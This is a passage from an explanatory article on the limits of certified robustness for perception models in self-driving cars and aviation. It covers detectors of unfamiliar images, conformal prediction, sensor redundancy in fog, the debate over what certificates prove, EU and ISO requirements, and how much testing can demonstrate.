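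For ordinary networks, they replace the unknown Lipschitz constant with a local estimate. On CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected all the attacks tested, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of them. At an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training cut that to 32.2%.

### What false alarms cost

Even a 5% false-alarm rate means 90 false alarms a minute for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. If the car handed control back to the driver only after five alarms in a row, and errors were independent between frames, false alarms would cause a handover about once in 30 hours of driving.

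Neighbouring frames look alike, though. If the overall rate is still 5% but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, five in a row occur about every 10 seconds. With 30 seconds for each handover and restart, the system would be available only a quarter of the time. Requiring a longer run of alarms would help, but the system would then react later to real fog.

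Most alarms may also be false. If 1% of frames are foggy, and the detector catches 54% of those but also flags 5% of the rest, 100,000 frames produce 540 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones. Drivers who learn to ignore the warning would lose most of its benefit.

### Answering with a set of labels

Conformal prediction allows a more gradual response, since it returns several labels when the prediction is uncertain. A car that gets the set {50, 80} for a speed-limit sign can drive at 50.

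Engineers build such sets for the sign reader by holding back 999 labelled images and scoring how badly the true label fits the model's output on each. They take the 900th smallest score as a cut-off, and on the road the system returns every label that scores no higher than this. If the new image is exchangeable with the other 999, meaning that their order carries no information, its true label's score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

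The 90% coverage is an average over all images. If 5% of images are foggy, the sets could contain the right label for 92.7% of clear images but only 40% of foggy ones and still reach 90% overall. If the whole journey is foggy, the new images are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

Aolaritei and colleagues divide the extensions that relax this assumption into three families, including reweighting and sequential methods. Reweighting gives more influence to old images that resemble the new ones, but it requires knowing how much more common each kind of image has become. Sequential methods adjust the cut-off as results come in. *When Environments Shift* points out that the guarantees of adaptive sequential methods hold only on average over time, so these methods may fail during a critical minute of fog.

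The third family uses ambiguity sets. If $F(q)$ is the share of ordinary images whose true label scores at most $q$, the share under the worst shift that Aolaritei and colleagues allow is

$$F(q-\varepsilon)-\rho .$$

Here $\rho$ is still the fraction of images that may change arbitrarily, but $\varepsilon$ now limits how far a small change, including an attack, can move a score. For example, the cut-off might cover 95% of ordinary images, and a cut-off lower by $\varepsilon$ might cover 90%. If $\rho$ is 5%, the guaranteed coverage is then 85%. Finding $\varepsilon$ for a given attack requires a limit on how fast the score changes with the image, which is again the Lipschitz constant.

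*When Environments Shift* applies the idea to planning a path among moving obstacles. The system observes a condition such as visibility or traffic density, and a diffusion model generates calibration data for that condition. The planner then avoids regions that should contain the obstacles with a chosen probability. The method enlarges these regions to allow for the diffusion model's error, so the guarantee depends on a limit on that error, much as TaxiNet's guarantee depends on its generator.

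### Two sensors in the same fog

Adding a second sensor looks like the simplest remedy. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that demonstrating an extremely low accident rate through test driving alone would take more than a billion hours. But if two systems fail independently, and each fails about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. The paper acknowledges that fog affects both cameras and lidar, but argues that they will probably make different mistakes. For example, the camera might miss an object, while the lidar detects one that isn't there.

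*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* adds that the usual practice of merging all the sensor data into a single picture provides overlapping coverage but not independence. It proposes separate channels, each able to drive the car alone.

Different mistakes help only if they stay different when it matters. In this invented example, fog occurs 1% of the time and the two sensors fail independently within each kind of weather:

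| | Clear | Fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor misses an obstacle | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 910 |
| Both miss it | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

An engineer who knew only one sensor's overall miss rate and assumed independence would square that rate and expect both sensors to miss 1 obstacle in 828,000. The true rate is about 80 times as high, even though the correlation between the two sensors' misses is only about 0.09 here.

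Neural networks trained for the same task can make many of the same errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested networks on simple classification problems and found that even the most diverse had a correlation close to 0.60. If two networks are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors have that correlation, both are wrong 0.6% of the time. The second network then prevents 40% of the first network's errors, compared with 99% if their errors were independent.

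Sensors can also fail together for reasons other than weather. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), radar and lidar can both fail to distinguish a stationary object from its background. The paper concludes that using different sensing principles reduces such shared causes of failure but can't eliminate them. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), redundancy works reasonably well when, for example, sunlight blinds a camera but not a radar. It works less well when software delays or freezes the data before the system combines them, or when a sensor is misaligned but otherwise appears to work normally.

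An attacker can deliberately create a shared cause of failure, as the stereo-camera attack did in a system that also used lidar. If an attack defeats both sensors on one journey in 1,000, both fail together at least that often, however rare their ordinary faults are.

Redundancy can also reduce availability. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses fewer obstacles, but it brakes for both sensors' false alarms.

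### Staying out of the fog

Restricting the operational design domain (the conditions in which a system may operate) removes a shared cause of sensor failure. If the car in the table never drives itself in fog, both sensors miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million obstacles.

Following the restriction requires the system to recognise fog. If it detects 90% of fog and drives on through the rest, the rate is about 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the rate without the restriction but 1,000 times the rate the rule is meant to achieve. With a detector that misses 46% of foggy images, the restriction would only about halve the original rate.

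A separate visibility sensor or a weather report would be a better basis for the rule restricting operation than the camera whose reliability is in doubt. This is easier at fixed sites such as airports, where someone can measure conditions for the whole site and stop operations. But weather data can't reveal an attack, so restricting operation addresses only natural distribution shift.

### What is left for perception to prove?

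| Measure | What perception no longer has to do | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Give the same answer under attack | The largest error on unattacked images, and the size of the attack |
| Closed-loop verification | Be right in every frame | That the generator covers what the camera will see |
| Detecting unfamiliar images | Be right on images the detector rejects | That the detector recognises them, even under attack |
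| Conformal prediction | Settle on one label | That new data resemble the calibration data, or differ by a known amount |
| Redundant sensors | Work when another sensor does | That failures have no important shared cause |
| Restricted operation | Work in excluded conditions | That the system notices when it leaves the permitted ones |

The safety filter and restricted operation most clearly reduce what perception must be certified to do. With the filter, perception only has to keep its error within a bound, which is often a much weaker requirement than giving an unchanging answer. When a separate instrument is used to restrict operation, the camera does not need to be certified for the excluded conditions. Closed-loop verification also helps by identifying which errors the vehicle can tolerate, but it shifts the hardest part of the problem to the generator.

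Adding a detector mostly shifts the need for certification to the detector, because a detector that works from the same image is another perception model with the same weaknesses. Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty in a more useful form but adds no knowledge about new conditions. A redundant sensor helps with faults that affect only one sensor, such as mud on a lens, but helps much less against fog or an attacker who targets both sensors.

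The filter and restricted operation also complement each other. Engineers could measure $e$ only in the permitted conditions, use a separate instrument to keep the vehicle within them, and use the filter to handle attacks of up to $\epsilon$. The gap that fog opens in GUARDIAN's proof would then be much smaller. Some of it would remain, because $e$ would still be measured on a finite sample of images, and an attacker with a sticker or a lamp could exceed $\epsilon$.

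## What may be claimed for a deployed system?

"Certified" has two meanings here. In machine learning, a certificate is a proof about one model, one input and one set of changes to that input. In regulation, certification means that an authority has approved a product after examining the evidence about it. A car can pass the European speed-assistance test drive without any proof about its sign reader, and could still fail even if the sign reader had a large certified radius on every test image.

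### What is a certificate worth for security?

Researchers disagree about what may be claimed for a deployed system. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security". One reason is a problem they call detection without distinction. Papers usually describe a certified radius as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the image itself is clean. In deployment, an attacker may already have altered the image, and the nearest image with a different label may then be the clean one.

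Suppose a clean image of a 50 lies 1.0 from the border with the 80s. If an attacker moves it 1.6 straight across that border, it ends up 0.6 inside the region of the 80s, where it can get a valid certificate of radius 0.6 for the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate alone gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove what looks like the opposite. If a model answers only when it can certify the received image at radius $\epsilon$, then any image it answers on "is not an adversarial example". This holds because the attacker moved the image by at most $\epsilon$, so the clean image lies within $\epsilon$ of the received one. The certificate covers every image that close, so the model gives both the same label.

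The two results are compatible because Mangal and colleagues assume the attacker stays within $\epsilon$ and Cullen and colleagues don't. In the example above, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.6, but the attacker made a change of 1.6. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate protects the prediction from an attacker who is known to stay within the radius. "Not an adversarial example" means only that the attack didn't change the label. Someone may still have altered the image, and the model may misclassify the clean version too.

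The disagreement, then, is about whether there is good reason to assume that an attack will be small. Mangal and colleagues call robustness to small changes a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. They also argue that nobody can formally specify when two images mean the same thing, and that a second model trained to judge this could itself be attacked. These problems explain why researchers measure attacks with norms, but they don't give attackers a reason to keep their changes small. The assumption seems more reasonable for a medical scan that travels over a network and that a doctor also looks at than for a road sign, where a sticker can make a change of 27.

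### Refusing to answer without a certificate

Mangal and colleagues distinguish three uses of certification: during training, in testing before release, and on each input in operation. For testing, they prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack if the classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart and no allowed change to an input alters its true label.

A deployed system can reject any reading it can't certify, but an attack can then cause rejections that the usual certified accuracy doesn't measure. With smoothing or a Lipschitz network, an attack of size $\epsilon$ can reduce the certified radius by up to $\epsilon$, so the clean image needs a radius of at least $2\epsilon$ to guarantee a certificate at $\epsilon$ after the attack.

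The dual smoothing system described earlier certified 60.6% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1. Sampling error aside, if the system always answers, it is guaranteed to be right on 60.6% of those images under attacks of up to 0.5. If it answers only when it can certify the label at 0.5, it is guaranteed to answer correctly on 48.0%. In return, no attack of that size can change a label it accepts. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make a model less useful by causing it to reject inputs. A car that often loses its speed-limit reading might be safe but annoying, whereas an aircraft on approach may need an answer.

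### Choosing a scheme, and trusting it too much

Cullen and colleagues also complain that engineers lack clear criteria for choosing between certification methods. Papers rarely compare how much memory and time different methods need, or how easily the work can be split between processors. Smoothing runs the model many times, but the runs can all happen at once and need only enough memory to hold the model. Interval methods typically take a single pass but need a lot of memory. The annual verification competition compares programs under common conditions, but it doesn't include smoothing or Lipschitz networks.

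A certified radius is also hard to interpret without knowing the data, because there may be many other genuine images within a distance of 2 of a given image, or none.

Mangal and colleagues recommend Lipschitz-based training because its check is fast enough to run on every input. They report that the best deterministic certified accuracy on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 had risen by more than half in a few years. But smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet photographs at radius 1, so the best choice depends on how much time the system has for each image. An engineer can't make that choice from the accuracy figures alone, which supports the complaint.

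Another objection is that certificates can help an attacker. If a service reveals that an image has a certified radius of 0.5, the attacker needn't search within that distance. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. This makes sense for the radius of each live image, but publishing the certified accuracy on a test set reveals much less, and an attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate the radii anyway.

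Their last worry is that false confidence in a guarantee might lead a company to neglect other protection. They agree that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make people complacent. This is a prediction, since they don't measure what users of certified models believe. In 2023, Mangal and colleagues wrote that certified defences were not widely adopted, so there may have been few users to mislead. Still, anyone who states a radius can easily state the threat model with it as a precaution.

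### What European law requires

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, sets out requirements for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. It covers natural change and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and allows providers to use backup systems for this. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs, including, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions.

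The article contains no norm, radius or minimum accuracy and doesn't require a proof. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance guide, *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, lists documented error rates, reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions, and cybersecurity tests.

A provider could perhaps satisfy such a list by testing the model in fog and attacking it on clear images, without ever attacking it in fog. The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise treats distribution shift as non-adversarial robustness. Lawyers and engineers naturally separate the two, but fog can shrink a certified radius by more than half, so separate tests provide little evidence of how the model would withstand an attack in fog.

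CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples and is meant to give more detailed, objective criteria for deciding whether a defence is adequate. Publication is listed for January 2027.

Article 15 doesn't yet apply to anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I.

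A model already on sale by the relevant date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

The sign reader falls outside Article 15 even after those dates. *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the current list of product laws. Motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft are in Section B, where only a few articles of the Act apply, not including Article 15. Machinery, which includes many robots, moved there in 2026. Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 15 will apply to those that count as high-risk, unless the Commission decides that the medical rules already give equal protection.

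For Section B products, the Act works through the laws of each sector. Under the wording given in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts detailed technical rules for airport security equipment. The Act adds similar wording to vehicle law. This could eventually lead to a robustness test for sign readers, but for now the speed-assistance rules apply, with their exceptions for fog and vandalised signs.

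### Aviation, road vehicles and voluntary standards

European aviation guidance goes further towards a complete safety argument. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a conference of aviation authorities in September that it asks for evidence that an AI system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes robustness tests, checks on whether the training data are representative, and monitoring in service.

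EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will notice data drift or cyber threats. The framework includes both natural change and attacks, but the conference paper doesn't call for testing them together. It doesn't call for a mathematical certificate either, though an applicant could presumably offer one as evidence.

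Much of this is still provisional. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. A network that steered a taxiing aircraft with little or no human intervention would belong to a more advanced level. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, lists its machine-learning standard, ED-324, on its *WG 114* page as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

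For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger such failures, test the system under them, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also look for hazardous situations that nobody has yet identified. The standard covers conditions such as fog but not cybersecurity threats.

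ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI component meets its safety requirements. Vehicle security engineering has a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so a manufacturer has to connect the safety and security work itself, for example by having the security team test attacks in the conditions the safety team considers most hazardous.

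ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) comes closest to certified robustness. It explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. The engineer chooses the property and the set of changes, so the same method can cover a range of brightness or all pixel changes up to a given size. The standard doesn't specify how robust a sign reader has to be.

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. It describes adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main mitigations for attacks on a model's inputs, and discusses their limitations. The taxonomy is a voluntary reference that provides terms for describing a threat model, but it does not set a passing threshold for systems.

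| Text | What it asks for | Attack and natural change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Suitable measures and declared accuracy, in practice shown by tests | Both, in separate paragraphs |
| EASA's draft framework | An argument from tests and other evidence | Both, as separate questions |
| ISO 21448 | An argument from analysis and tests | Natural change |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument | Mainly safety, with security engineering in another standard |
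| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | A proof, if the engineer chooses formal methods | Whichever changes the engineer specifies |
| NIST's taxonomy | Nothing | Attack |

In medicine, approval traditionally depends on clinical trials and statistical validation. *Science of Safe AI* points out that these methods were designed for structured data with few variables, and that each new patient may differ from the training data. A trial can measure accuracy very well at five hospitals but provide little evidence of accuracy at a sixth with a different scanner.

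### How much can testing show?

Suppose the camera reads $n$ independently chosen signs without a mistake. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a perfect record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still give a perfect record 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. The number of trials needed rises quickly as the target gets stricter:

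| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

Aviation authorities limit failures that could destroy a large airliner to roughly one per billion flight hours. Ten thousand vehicles, each running for an hour a day, would need about 820 years to demonstrate that rate by testing alone.

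One failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so meeting the same target would take 4.7 billion trials. If engineers change the software to fix the failure, the count must, strictly speaking, start again, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

The trials also have to be independent. A camera that films one sign for ten seconds at 30 frames a second records 300 images. If errors in any two of those frames have a correlation of 0.9, the 300 images tell us about as much about the average error rate as

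$$\frac{300}{1+299\times0.9}\approx1.1$$

independent images. Tests should therefore count signs, not frames. Even different signs may not be independent if the car passes them all on one sunny afternoon.

The bound no longer holds when the distribution changes. Suppose a camera reads 3,000 signs correctly, 30 of them in fog. Its overall failure rate is at most 0.1%, but the best bound for a foggy day is about $3/30$, or 10%, because only the 30 foggy images count towards it. If the test contained no fog, it gives no bound for fog, however many clear images it included.

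A proof covers every allowed attack on a test image, but it doesn't remove the need to sample images. Even if a model were right and certified on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, up to about 1 in 17,000 new images from the same source could still be wrong or uncertified. With smoothing, the usual failure probability of 0.001 per certificate would also have to be far lower to meet a one-in-a-billion target.

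Robustness can also be tested with less computation by sampling random perturbations. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) notes that a single handwritten digit has more than $10^{200}$ possible neighbours, too many to check, and proposes exact hypothesis tests to measure how likely a random perturbation is to cause an error. If 3,000 random perturbations of an image cause no errors, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of such perturbations do. This is useful for sensor noise, which isn't chosen to cause errors. It gives little assurance against an attacker, who needs to find only one perturbation that does.

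### A claim for the road-sign camera

A manufacturer could combine a proof with these statistics in a claim like the following. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Software version 4.2 with its original camera. It reads speed limits from a cropped colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and always reports a reading. |
| Threat model | An attacker can change the cropped digital image by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 0.14. |
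| Proof | A Lipschitz certificate, with allowance for rounding errors, shows that no such change alters the reading of a certified image. |
| Clear daylight | We tested one image of each of 10,000 signs, chosen at random from the main roads of one country. The camera read 9,700 correctly, and 8,600 of those readings had a certificate. With 99.9% confidence, it reads at least 84% of such signs correctly under any allowed attack. |
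| Light fog | We tested 1,000 signs chosen in the same way, with visibility between 200 and 500 metres. The camera read 850 correctly, and 450 of those readings had a certificate. With 99.9% confidence, it reads at least 39% of such signs correctly under any allowed attack. |
| Conditions not covered | Thicker fog, rain, snow, night, damaged or covered signs, and other countries. |
| Attacks not covered | Stickers, lamps, damage to the lens, and digital changes larger than 0.14. |
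| Assumptions | Signs met in use resemble the test signs. No allowed change alters what a sign means. The attacker can't move the crop. A separate sensor detects thick fog and switches the camera off. |
| Expiry | The claim ends when the software, the camera or the design of the signs changes. Until then, we check 500 newly labelled signs every month. |

The proof covers what an attacker can do to each certified image. The 84% and 39% come from applying the Hoeffding bound to the shares of test images that were certified, which were 86% and 45% respectively. The bound lowers the fog figure more because the fog test had only a tenth as many images, and so a larger sampling error. The calculation does not test the assumptions, so the manufacturer would need separate evidence for each, such as tests of the fog sensor.

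Without the radius, the 84% would sound better than it is. A change of 0.14, spread evenly over such a small image, moves each value by about two-thirds of a grey level. The claim also gives separate results for clear weather and fog, because an average would depend on how much fog the testers happened to include. It does not cover accidents, which also depend on the driver and the rest of the car.

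The monthly check can catch only fairly large changes. At the original 97% accuracy, 500 signs produce about 15 errors, and an alarm set at 27 errors would rarely go off by chance. It would almost certainly detect a fall to 90%, but it would miss a fall to 96% in more than nine months out of ten. The manufacturer would also have to recalculate the certificates on the same 500 signs to catch a loss of certified robustness like the one at the new hospital.
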